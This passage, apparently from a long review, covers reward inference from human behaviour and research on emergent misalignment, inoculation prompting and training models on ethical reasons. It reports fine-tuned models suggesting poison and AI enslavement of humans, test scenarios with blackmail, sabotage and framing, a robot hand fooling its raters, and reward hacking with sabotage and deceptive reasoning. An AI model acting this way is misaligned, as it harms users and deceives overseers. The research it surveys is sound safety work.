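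These pairs are simple because they contain the person's behaviour and almost nothing else. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything a person would do is 1,000,000 bits long, and turning it into one of the absurd pairs takes another 100 bits. No pair that fits can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces all of the behaviour. Suppose also that a sensible account of the person's aims and errors takes 1,001,000 bits. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the sensible account is 2⁹⁰⁰ times less likely a priori than the absurd one.

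Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account is longer because it would have to record many details about people's mistakes, but they don't prove this. In one experiment, for instance, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next.

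A related result, which doesn't depend on that argument, is that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. If we reverse every reward in the sensible account and have the planner reverse them back before it plans, the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer.

Both results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a reward function take little code. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't let simplicity identify the true pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex doesn't either, because other absurd pairs can divide their complexity evenly between the two.

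### The easy problem that is still hard

Christiano had reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes every practical obstacle, but he still considered it wide open.

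His argument depends on what makes one model of a person better than another. Machine-learning researchers normally prefer the model that predicts more accurately. But a perfectly accurate model of a chess player predicts the blunders along with the good moves, and a system that acts on it will play exactly as well as the player. To play better, the system has to know which moves were blunders, and the list of moves doesn't mark them. We recognise them because we know that chess players want to win.

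Christiano therefore considers the model of mistakes the main part of the problem, because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour a helpful system should keep and which it should correct. He doubts that writing such a model is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. He also thinks cognitive scientists might eventually conclude that the question of what the brain is optimising has no well-defined answer. The most principled answer might be reproductive success, which isn't what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

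### Assuming what counts as a mistake

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as behaving reasonably, which they didn't learn from observation alone. One of these *normative assumptions* is that others generally try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore don't see people's success as a counterexample to the theorem, which covers inference without such assumptions.

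*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person improves with practice, not that they are already nearly rational. Either their choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, or they are a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that some methods of inferring rewards have guarantees in these settings, and that other guarantees are impossible.

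Another option is to learn a person's strategy from tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did with people's false beliefs. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tested this in small grid worlds with 12 simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, five had biases such as overconfidence, short-sightedness or giving in to temptation, and the other six were versions of these with Boltzmann noise. A neural network represented the demonstrator's planner. In one version of the method, the network first learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the second, it had no known rewards, but learned to imitate an optimal planner before adapting to the demonstrator.

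Each inferred reward function's score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing that function. The last column shows how often each method predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions in new layouts.

| What the learner assumes | Reward collected (average of 12 demonstrators) | Actions predicted (optimal demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 67% | 61% |
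| The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 60% |
| Goals are known in 7,000 tasks | 90% | 62% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal | 86% | 64% |
| None of these | 3% | 72% |

The learner with none of these assumptions predicted actions best but collected almost no reward. It had found a planner and a reward function that fitted together, but the reward function meant little without that particular planner. This result illustrates Christiano's argument that a more accurate model of behaviour can be a worse guide to what the demonstrator wanted.

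Shah told Filan in an interview about the paper that he was surprised how little known goals improved on assuming near-optimality. The neural network was also a poor planner. For all six demonstrators without noise, an exact planner that made no allowance for bias collected more reward than the network that had learned from known goals. The exact planner's reward fell to about 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators, though, so its advantage depended on the demonstrator not being random. These results date from 2019 and involve no real people. A better planning network might make known goals more useful, but the method would still need an assumption.

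Learning from known goals is also consistent with the theorem, since somebody has to supply the goals. It does rule out the self-defeating agent, because a person who walks towards known rewards isn't trying to avoid them. But the learner must then assume that the person plans the same way when their goal is unknown. This may be false, since someone who plans well at chess may be bad at sticking to a diet.

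Known goals are easiest to find where there are rules. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that took winning the game as the server's goal. This let the researchers infer how players believed serve direction affected their chances. Filan mentions economists' trick of paying people in lottery tickets in experiments. If people want to win, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much to them as one, which isn't generally true of money.

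### Listening, and looking inside

The simplest way to find out whether someone wants tea is to ask, but the theorem still applies to the answer, because speaking is an action and the policy in the theorem covers every action. A thoroughly self-defeating person who wanted coffee would say "tea", just as a rational person who wanted tea would. To learn anything from the answer, the listener has to assume that people's statements about what they want are usually true. This assumption is far more plausible than perfect rationality, and it lets the listener use a great deal of evidence, but behaviour alone can't confirm it.

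People's reports of their own values are not always true. They can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. A person's account of which of their choices were mistakes is therefore useful but inconclusive evidence.

Large language models have learned a lot of what people say about each other's aims, probably including many of their shared normative assumptions. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk given when she led AI safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) says she used to worry that a robot told to tidy a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards. By 2024, Google's Gemini could tell her that the owner probably cared about it. She now worried that developers had no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the goal a system pursues. When she asked a model whether it would make people merely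 think they were happy, it answered no if it had to explain itself and yes if it didn't.

Evidence from inside an agent can distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are so good. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Either explanation fits her call, but if she were a computer program, we could look inside it to see which calculation she had made.

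This avoids the theorem's premise that behaviour is all the observer has, but the observer then has to know that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that chance. A human Alice's brain has no such labels, so interpreting it would need its own assumptions.

### Staying with narrow tasks

Christiano accepts that goal inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of error is roughly right. Rawat and Rust report that a 2024 system used IRL on 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off things like traffic, distance and scenery, and that it improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16% to 24%.

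This approach is consistent with the theorem and uses a task where the missing assumption is nearly true, since hardly anyone drives to work by a route they hate. It is sensible for the same reason that an observer can trust a lift passenger's choice of button, but success on this task gives little reason to expect success elsewhere. Christiano's examples of harder tasks are designing a city, running a company and setting good policies, where people's mistakes are more complicated and it is often unclear what counts as a mistake.

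### Keeping the question open

A learner doesn't have to choose a single reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that fits the evidence and look for the choice that does best under the worst of them. This is a good way to handle the kitchen bonus, because the candidate reward functions are mostly alike. But if the learner also allows every planner, it can't exclude any reward function, and its choice is no better than a coin toss.

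Asking a question can be better than hedging. Suppose a robot is 80% sure that its owner wants tea. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and interrupting the owner subtracts 0.1. Bringing tea has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while asking first and then bringing the right drink is worth 0.9. The robot should ask unless it is more than 95% sure.

This calculation assumes that the answer is reliable. If the robot thinks the owner is as likely to name the wrong drink as the right one, it learns nothing from the answer and loses 0.1 by asking. So the theorem applies to asking too. But asking is more practical, because it requires only one modest assumption about honest answers, while watching requires a detailed theory of how people plan. Shah told Filan that to plan a city, he would want an AI system to read books on the subject, survey the future residents and check its proposals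 with the user. He expected inference from watching people to contribute much less than a fifth of the useful information. Dragan similarly wants systems to learn that people expect them to ask for oversight before consequential decisions.

Sometimes the demonstrator has no settled preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers people with competing values that they can't reduce to one scale. Someone might choose a job near their parents on Monday and a better-paid job far away on Tuesday, because neither is better overall. A learner that assumes one reward function and some random error will treat this inconsistency as a mistake. The paper shows that forcing such a person to choose makes them look error-prone even if they are fully rational. An assistant that can record "neither is better" as an answer avoids this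 misreading.

### What a wrong model costs

Every method needs some model of the demonstrator, so it matters how accurate that model has to be. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the function ranks all policies correctly. They find that the error is often not guaranteed to be small, even when the model of the demonstrator is only slightly wrong.

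In the kitchen example, suppose the learner assumes that the person discounts each step by 0.9 when the real figure is 0.95. At 0.9, the bonus and charges cancel, so the learner has no reason to reject them. At 0.95, someone who enters the kitchen and stays loses 4.5 − 9.5 = −5. The learner also has no reason to reject a bonus and charges 1,000 times larger, which would outweigh everything else the person cares about. If the two figures were closer, a larger bonus and charges would do the same damage. Skalse and Abate prove that under any mistake about the discount rate, however slight, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true of any mistake about what the person's actions do.

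They also prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can correspond to an almost maximal error. Suppose tea is worth 0.001 more than coffee to someone with β = 1. They choose tea 50.025% of the time. If coffee were worth 0.001 more, they would choose tea 49.975% of the time, and an observer would need millions of choices to tell the two cases apart. Yet the two reward functions rank the drinks in opposite orders. The mistake does little harm when people choose almost at random because they barely care, but it is serious when they care a great deal and are bad at choosing.

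A wrong β, on the other hand, does no harm in this analysis, because it only rescales the inferred rewards without changing their ranking. But the analysis assumes that the learner knows exactly how often the person chooses each action. With only a few observations, overestimating β is harmful, as it was for the onlooker who was 99.8% sure about the wine.

All of these worst cases show that no guarantee exists, but they don't show how often a learner will go wrong. A learner that knows the reward depends only on a few features, such as time and distance, may be able to rule out strange kitchen bonuses, provided those features include everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments from 2021 in which wrong models of people led to large errors, but more accurate models led to smaller ones. That is a reason to keep improving the models, even though Skalse and Abate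 think none will ever be free of error.

### Did they want it, or just expect it?

Mistaken assumptions about a demonstrator's beliefs are especially easy to make, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can produce the same behaviour. Suppose carrying an umbrella takes 1 unit of effort. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 10% and would put in 20 units to avoid getting wet expects to save 2 units by carrying it. So does someone who thinks the chance is 50% and would put in 4. Both carry umbrellas every day. If they learned that the real chance was 10%, the second person would expect to save only 0.4 units and would leave the umbrella at home.

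According to Rawat and Rust, economists often deal with this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. On that assumption, anyone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 10% must hate getting wet. If the person instead overestimates the chance of rain, an assistant that makes this assumption will buy them an expensive raincoat when it should have shown them the forecast.

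Even when observers know an agent's goal, they may not be able to predict its choices in new conditions from its past behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes an AI system that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known measure of benefit. It has learned exactly what each treatment does for its usual patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two sets of beliefs about how blood pressure affects the disease fit all the data equally well, but would lead the system to choose opposite treatments. On a scale from −1 to 1, its preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so observers can't rule out either choice. They can sometimes rule one out if the new conditions were common in the original data.

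*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies the distinction to people who rate an AI system's behaviour. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. Evaluators watching the video thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings. A learner that links those ratings to what actually happened infers that people like hovering. A learner with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs can link the ratings to grasping instead.

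Knowing how evaluators rate each clip and what they believe happened in it is not always enough to recover what they value. Suppose they care about grasping and lifting, and in every clip they believe either that both happened or that neither did. We can then infer the combined value of the two from their ratings, but not how much each contributes. A clip in which they believe the hand grasped the ball without lifting it would let us separate them. In general, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluators' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

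Lang and Forré first assume that the learner knows exactly what evaluators believe, which it usually won't. They then prove that a more flexible model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true one can, and suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations. They haven't yet tested this. The learner would also still rely on assumptions about how those representations relate to human beliefs.

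Like Giles and Chan's beginners, people with a known bias can reveal more about their preferences than rational people do. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards of different sizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't reveal which they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which does reveal their preference.

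## Do language models pick up the intent behind their training examples?

Developers often teach a language model how to respond by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. Each example pairs a request with a response, and training makes that response more likely, which is behaviour cloning in form. But the examples cover only a tiny fraction of the requests the model will later receive, and they don't determine how it should answer the rest.

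Suppose a model is trained on examples of an assistant writing code with a security hole. It could learn to write insecure code, to be careless in general, or to harm the people it talks to. All three fit the examples, but they lead to different answers when someone asks for marriage advice. The model's answer depends on what purpose it has, in effect, inferred from the examples.

### The same code for two kinds of user

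Betley and colleagues ran this experiment in early 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples in which a user asks for something simple, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the two main models they fine-tuned were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model anyone can download and fine-tune.

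They then asked questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, a model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. In another answer, a model recommended that AIs enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means conflicting with what developers and users want. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a selection of questions 20% of the time and to a larger set 5.9% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

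Owain Evans, a member of the team who had also worked on the 2015 model of doughnuts and temptation, described the control experiments in a talk. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, gives these results for GPT-4o on eight questions:

| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | About 20% |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a legitimate reason such as a class | Almost none |
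| Secure code | Almost none |
| Going along with harmful requests | Almost none |

The first two rows have the same code, so the difference between them must come from the requests. The last row is evidence against the suggestion in *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* that fine-tuning merely broke the controls developers had added to the model. A model without those controls should help with harmful requests, but the model trained on insecure code mostly refused them.

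Stronger models were often more affected. GPT-3.5 Turbo misbehaved less than GPT-4o, and the newer GPT-4.1 misbehaved more. GPT-4o mini didn't misbehave at all unless the researchers asked for code. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that a model may need to understand why the behaviour is bad: that the code has a security hole, that the user didn't want one, and that the user may run the code without noticing. Weaker models do become misaligned after training on bad medical advice, where the harm is perhaps easier to recognise.

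### What sort of assistant would write this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest version of the view that models pick up a motive from their training examples. A language model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, and to do that well it has to simulate the people and fictional characters in that text. The assistant that users talk to is another such character. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like, and training makes the assistant more like a character who would give that response.

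Bayes' rule shows why the request matters. Suppose the assistant has a 99% chance of being helpful and a 1% chance of being malicious, and that a helpful assistant leaves an unannounced security hole in simple code 1% of the time, while a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one example with a hole, the chance that the assistant is malicious rises to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or 34%. After two, it is 96%. But if the user asked for the hole, either assistant would probably supply it, so the chance stays at about 1%. Similarly, when an adult switches on a lamp with her forehead because her hands are full, her action is little evidence that she would do so with her hands free. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* compares training on unrequested holes to learning to bully, and training on requested ones to learning to play a bully in a school play.

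No part of training performs this calculation explicitly. The account is also incomplete without a reason why the model becomes malicious about everything, since an assistant that sabotages code but is otherwise kind would fit the examples just as well. Evans suggests that such a character starts with a low probability because it hardly ever appears in text. He also points out that all of the examples show bad behaviour, so nothing in the training data pushes the model to stay kind elsewhere. This second reason would apply even to a system that represented no characters.

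Some evidence comes from inside the models, where OpenAI found a pattern of activity that becomes stronger when this misbehaviour appears. Strengthening the pattern directly made a model less aligned, and weakening it made the model more aligned. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes several such patterns, including one for a toxic persona. It also reports emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts.

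So something like a character trait does seem to control the behaviour, but this doesn't show how the examples strengthen it. The model may use the circumstances, including what the user wanted, to work out why somebody would write such code. Or bad code may be associated with other bad things in the text the model learned from.

Results from some harmless training data fit the motive account less naturally. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it became somewhat misaligned too. They suggest that the model detects malice in these answers. Perhaps people who announce strange tastes are often trolling, but in that case the model would be associating kinds of text with each other, rather than inferring why someone likes recorder solos.

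If examples are evidence about character, a model that initially predicts good behavior from AIs might be harder to misalign through fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models that had learned from different mixtures of text, one with extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence against the motive account, because a few examples can outweigh a strong initial expectation. With the invented figures above, each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so four of them would overcome initial odds of a million to one against it.

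### Asking for the bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues' main experiments offer a different explanation of the classroom result. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to show an unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In a simple case, the examples were maths answers in Spanish and capital letters. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, GPT-4.1 later answered in English, often in capitals. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples, the broad misbehaviour almost disappeared.

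Their explanation is that the instruction makes the response less surprising, so training pushes the model less to change its general behavior. For a simple choice between two responses, the push from each example is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives to the response in the example. If an instruction raises P from 1% to 90%, the push falls about tenfold, because 1 − P drops from 0.99 to 0.10.

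Requests for insecure code for a class could work in the same way. Tan and colleagues point to two findings:

- Models trained on the classroom version still write insecure code, about as often as those trained on the original version. 
- Adding "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to unrelated questions brings back some misaligned answers. The same sentence has no such effect on the original model.

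Both findings fit better with a model that has learned a bad trait and tied it to a context than with one that has understood the teacher's purpose. We would expect a model that understood the purpose to supply security holes to people who want them, and a mention of a class would be the thing least likely to make it malicious.

The method also works on behavior that needs no motive, such as answering in Spanish. An explanation that covers both answering in Spanish and acting maliciously is simpler than one that covers only malice.

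However, the meaning of the instruction also matters. An instruction that closely resembled an effective one but didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a small model that a character called Alice answers in German. They then trained it on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", which kept it from also answering in German as another character, Bob. The instruction didn't work without the earlier training about Alice. The model was using what it had learned about Alice, though this was a habit of hers rather than an aim.

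### Misbehaviour tied to a context

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), a group that includes members of the original team, followed up the classroom result in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom examples seven times and asked the usual eight questions. Almost none of the answers were misaligned. When they added a note saying that the answer was for a class, would contain no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. One answer to a question about gender roles said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note.

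GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%, so the original team did not miss a large problem in their main model. But the GPT-4.1 result is hard to explain if the request removed all evidence of malice.

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were recipes for ordinary dishes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. This supports Evans's point about the lack of a push in the other direction, because the bad behaviour stayed close to its original setting once some examples showed good behaviour.

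Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When instructed to put its answer in a snippet of Python code, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time.

These cues still trigger a broad range of misbehaviour, not just answers involving poisoned fish after a mention of a fishing trip or bad code after the classroom note. Dubiński and colleagues therefore say the models have learned conditional personas. This combines the two accounts, since a model may represent something like a malicious character and also have wrongly learned that classrooms are where it appears.

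Training on the model's own responses, called *on-policy* training, reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction in place. To give the model something to learn, they first removed every answer containing a word that began with "a". For comparison, they also trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from another model, Qwen3-32B.

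After on-policy training, instructions that resembled the training instruction, or meant the opposite, produced no misaligned answers. The exact training instruction still produced them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's answers. On-policy training also helped another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. These results fit the surprise account, since a model already assigns high probability to its own answers.

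Including written reasoning in the examples seemed to help as well. With the training instruction in place, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on answers that Qwen wrote without reasoning first, 6.3% when Qwen reasoned first but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training, and 3.1% when the reasoning was included. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gives an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user wants one, but most of the improvement came even when the reasoning was deleted.

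### Looking at internal states

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) investigated why some instructions bring misbehaviour back. They trained Qwen models of two sizes on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction in place. After training, the smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction and 48.1% of the time with the training instruction. Other instructions produced rates in between.

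The researchers recorded each model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network, just before it began to answer. They then measured how similar the state under each new instruction was to the average state during training. The table compares how well this similarity and the similarity of the instructions as text correlated with how strongly each instruction brought the behaviour back.

| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
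|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, smaller model | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, larger model | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, smaller model | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, larger model | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This helps explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a cue, since it may put the network in a similar state. The finding doesn't show what that state represents. The state could include an estimate of somebody's motive, but the measure worked equally well for capital letters, which require no such estimate. The results are also only correlations, because Kwon and colleagues didn't alter the hidden states to see whether the behaviour changed.

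Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the motive account more directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from the training examples in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the examples tended to draw more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Telling a model to be evil instead produced no such pattern, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil character.

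They also rewrote training examples in a different format but kept their content. For example, bad medical advice about donating blood became a computer function that applied the same wrong rule. On average, changing the format cut the misbehaviour by 52.5%. A model that worked out motives from content alone shouldn't be so sensitive to format. But the rewriting may also have changed the evidence about motive, because lying to a patient who asks for advice looks more malicious than writing a function with a mistake in it.

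Distance shows that the effect spreads from the examples in a fairly orderly way. But it doesn't rule out some shift in the model's character, which could itself be stronger in familiar settings.

### Ten thousand right answers

If models were good at inferring the reasons behind examples, many examples of the right choice should teach them to choose well elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic that tested something close to this. The experiments used fictional situations in which an AI system could further its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

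The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar situations and kept only those in which the assistant made the right choice. Fine-tuning on these reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, be open and respect rules, which they removed before training. In these responses, the assistant made the same right choices but also tended to explain its ethical reasons. Fine-tuning on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

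The weak result from the 10,000 unexplained choices matters because the model seems to have learned that the good behaviour was specific to those situations. Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well 78% of the time, so one more good choice is only slight evidence that an assistant always behaves well. Each good choice is 1 / 0.78 = 1.28 times as likely from an assistant that always behaves well as from Claude Sonnet 4, so 20 of them would favour that explanation by about 140 to 1. An ideal observer would have needed far fewer than 10,000 to reach it, unless it thought the good behaviour was specific to those situations.

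A much smaller dataset did as well as the one with reasons. In its conversations, a user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice but is not asked to act. The dataset had 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and improved the model as much as a set of the earlier kind 28 times larger. The model trained on it also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour.

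To make this dataset, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, drafted a reply, and rewrote the reply to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document describing how the company wants it to behave. Kutasov and colleagues then left out individual steps:

| Training data | Rate of unethical choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Advice, without rewriting the replies | 19% |
| Advice, without revising the questions | 2% |
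| Advice, all steps | About 1% |

Almost all the benefit came from rewriting the replies, even though the drafts already came from a model with instructions to follow the constitution.

### Is a stated reason an inferred one?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. An unexplained refusal to blackmail someone could come from decency, fear of getting caught, or not noticing the chance, and some of the unexplained transcripts did largely ignore the unethical option. A reply that gives reasons removes much of this ambiguity, but it states the intent, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

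A model could also benefit without learning any reasons, by copying a habit of writing about ethics before acting. Once it has written that blackmail would betray its principles, it is unlikely to continue with a sentence that carries out the blackmail. The advice dataset is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because giving advice is quite different from operating a company's email, but ethical language could still carry over from one to the other. The rewriting step may also have made replies longer, clearer or better judged, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the reasons.

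Other training material suggests that explanation and demonstration work best together. Kutasov and colleagues cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, many of which explained why the characters acted as they did. They aren't sure whether the explanations were necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) took documents about a charter for AI behaviour and replaced demonstrations of certain clauses with the same amount of description. Models trained on the changed documents followed those clauses less well.

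### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers also train models without demonstrations, by rewarding them for results that a computer can check. In a 2025 study, which Evans describes to 80,000 Hours, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude model this way on programming tasks. Some of the tasks had a loophole that let the model get the reward without doing all the work, and it learned to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It also began to misbehave outside programming tasks, and when the researchers used it on real code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

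Dubiński and colleagues report that further safety training on conversations eliminated misalignment in conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted more independently. They also report that telling the model during training that cheating was allowed reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%.

The cheating resembles an outcome-only learner's mistake. A program can pass a check because it works or because it uses a trick, just as a box can end up in storage because someone was tidying up or because they were clearing the way. In both cases, the record of success doesn't include the limits on how to achieve it.

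But this model produced the attempts itself, so it had no demonstrator to misread. Training strengthened whatever scored well, whether or not the model represented what the developers wanted, as it may well have. Evans describes the model reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, that people wouldn't like this, and that it should therefore claim to be helpful. A better theory of people would help a robot that misreads the cracker box, but this model needed to be trained with a score that it couldn't earn by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues accordingly don't claim that teaching reasons would prevent reward hacking where the training encourages it.

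The effect of permission bears more directly on intent. Anthropic explains it by saying that cheating on request is not evidence of malice. Tan and colleagues' account also fits the effect, because permission makes cheating less surprising.

### Separating intent from association

The classroom experiment changed the purpose of the code and the wording of the request together. A better experiment would keep the words the same and make the purpose depend on how they combine. Tan and colleagues' lesson about Alice suggests a way to do this. Researchers could first teach a model, in separate documents, that Alice's red server is for practice and her blue one is live, while Bob's blue server is for practice and his red one is live. They could then fine-tune two copies on the same insecure code:

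| | Where the insecure code goes | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Alice's red server and Bob's blue server | Nobody |
| Copy 2 | Alice's blue server and Bob's red server | Real users |

Each name and colour appears equally often in both sets, so neither is a cue on its own. If the second copy misbehaved more on unrelated questions, it would have had to combine the facts to distinguish a harmless exercise from an attack. If the copies behaved alike, the model might have failed to infer the purpose or to learn the facts, so researchers would need to test its knowledge of the servers separately.

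The experiments with ethical choices need a version in which nobody states a reason. In one set of transcripts, the assistant would refuse to cheat only when it would probably be caught. In another, it would also refuse when cheating was safe and would have helped it. The replies in both sets would be equally brief, without explanation. An observer who considers what the assistant gave up can tell that fear of discovery doesn't explain the second set. If training on that set led to better behaviour in unfamiliar situations, this would be evidence that the model had inferred the intent behind the refusals. Researchers would also have to check, perhaps with Li and colleagues' distance measure, that the examples in the second set weren't just closer to the test situations.

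A single rate of misbehaviour is also too crude to show what intent a model has inferred. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same rate can be misaligned in different ways. A model that has inferred carelessness from bad code should make careless mistakes elsewhere, while one that has inferred malice should deceive people. Experimenters could write examples that suggest one or the other and see whether the matching misbehaviour follows. They would also need to account for how traits ordinarily spread to new settings. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that a trait's strength in new settings often follows a regular relationship with its strength in the training setting, so an inferred motive would have to explain differences that this relationship doesn't predict.
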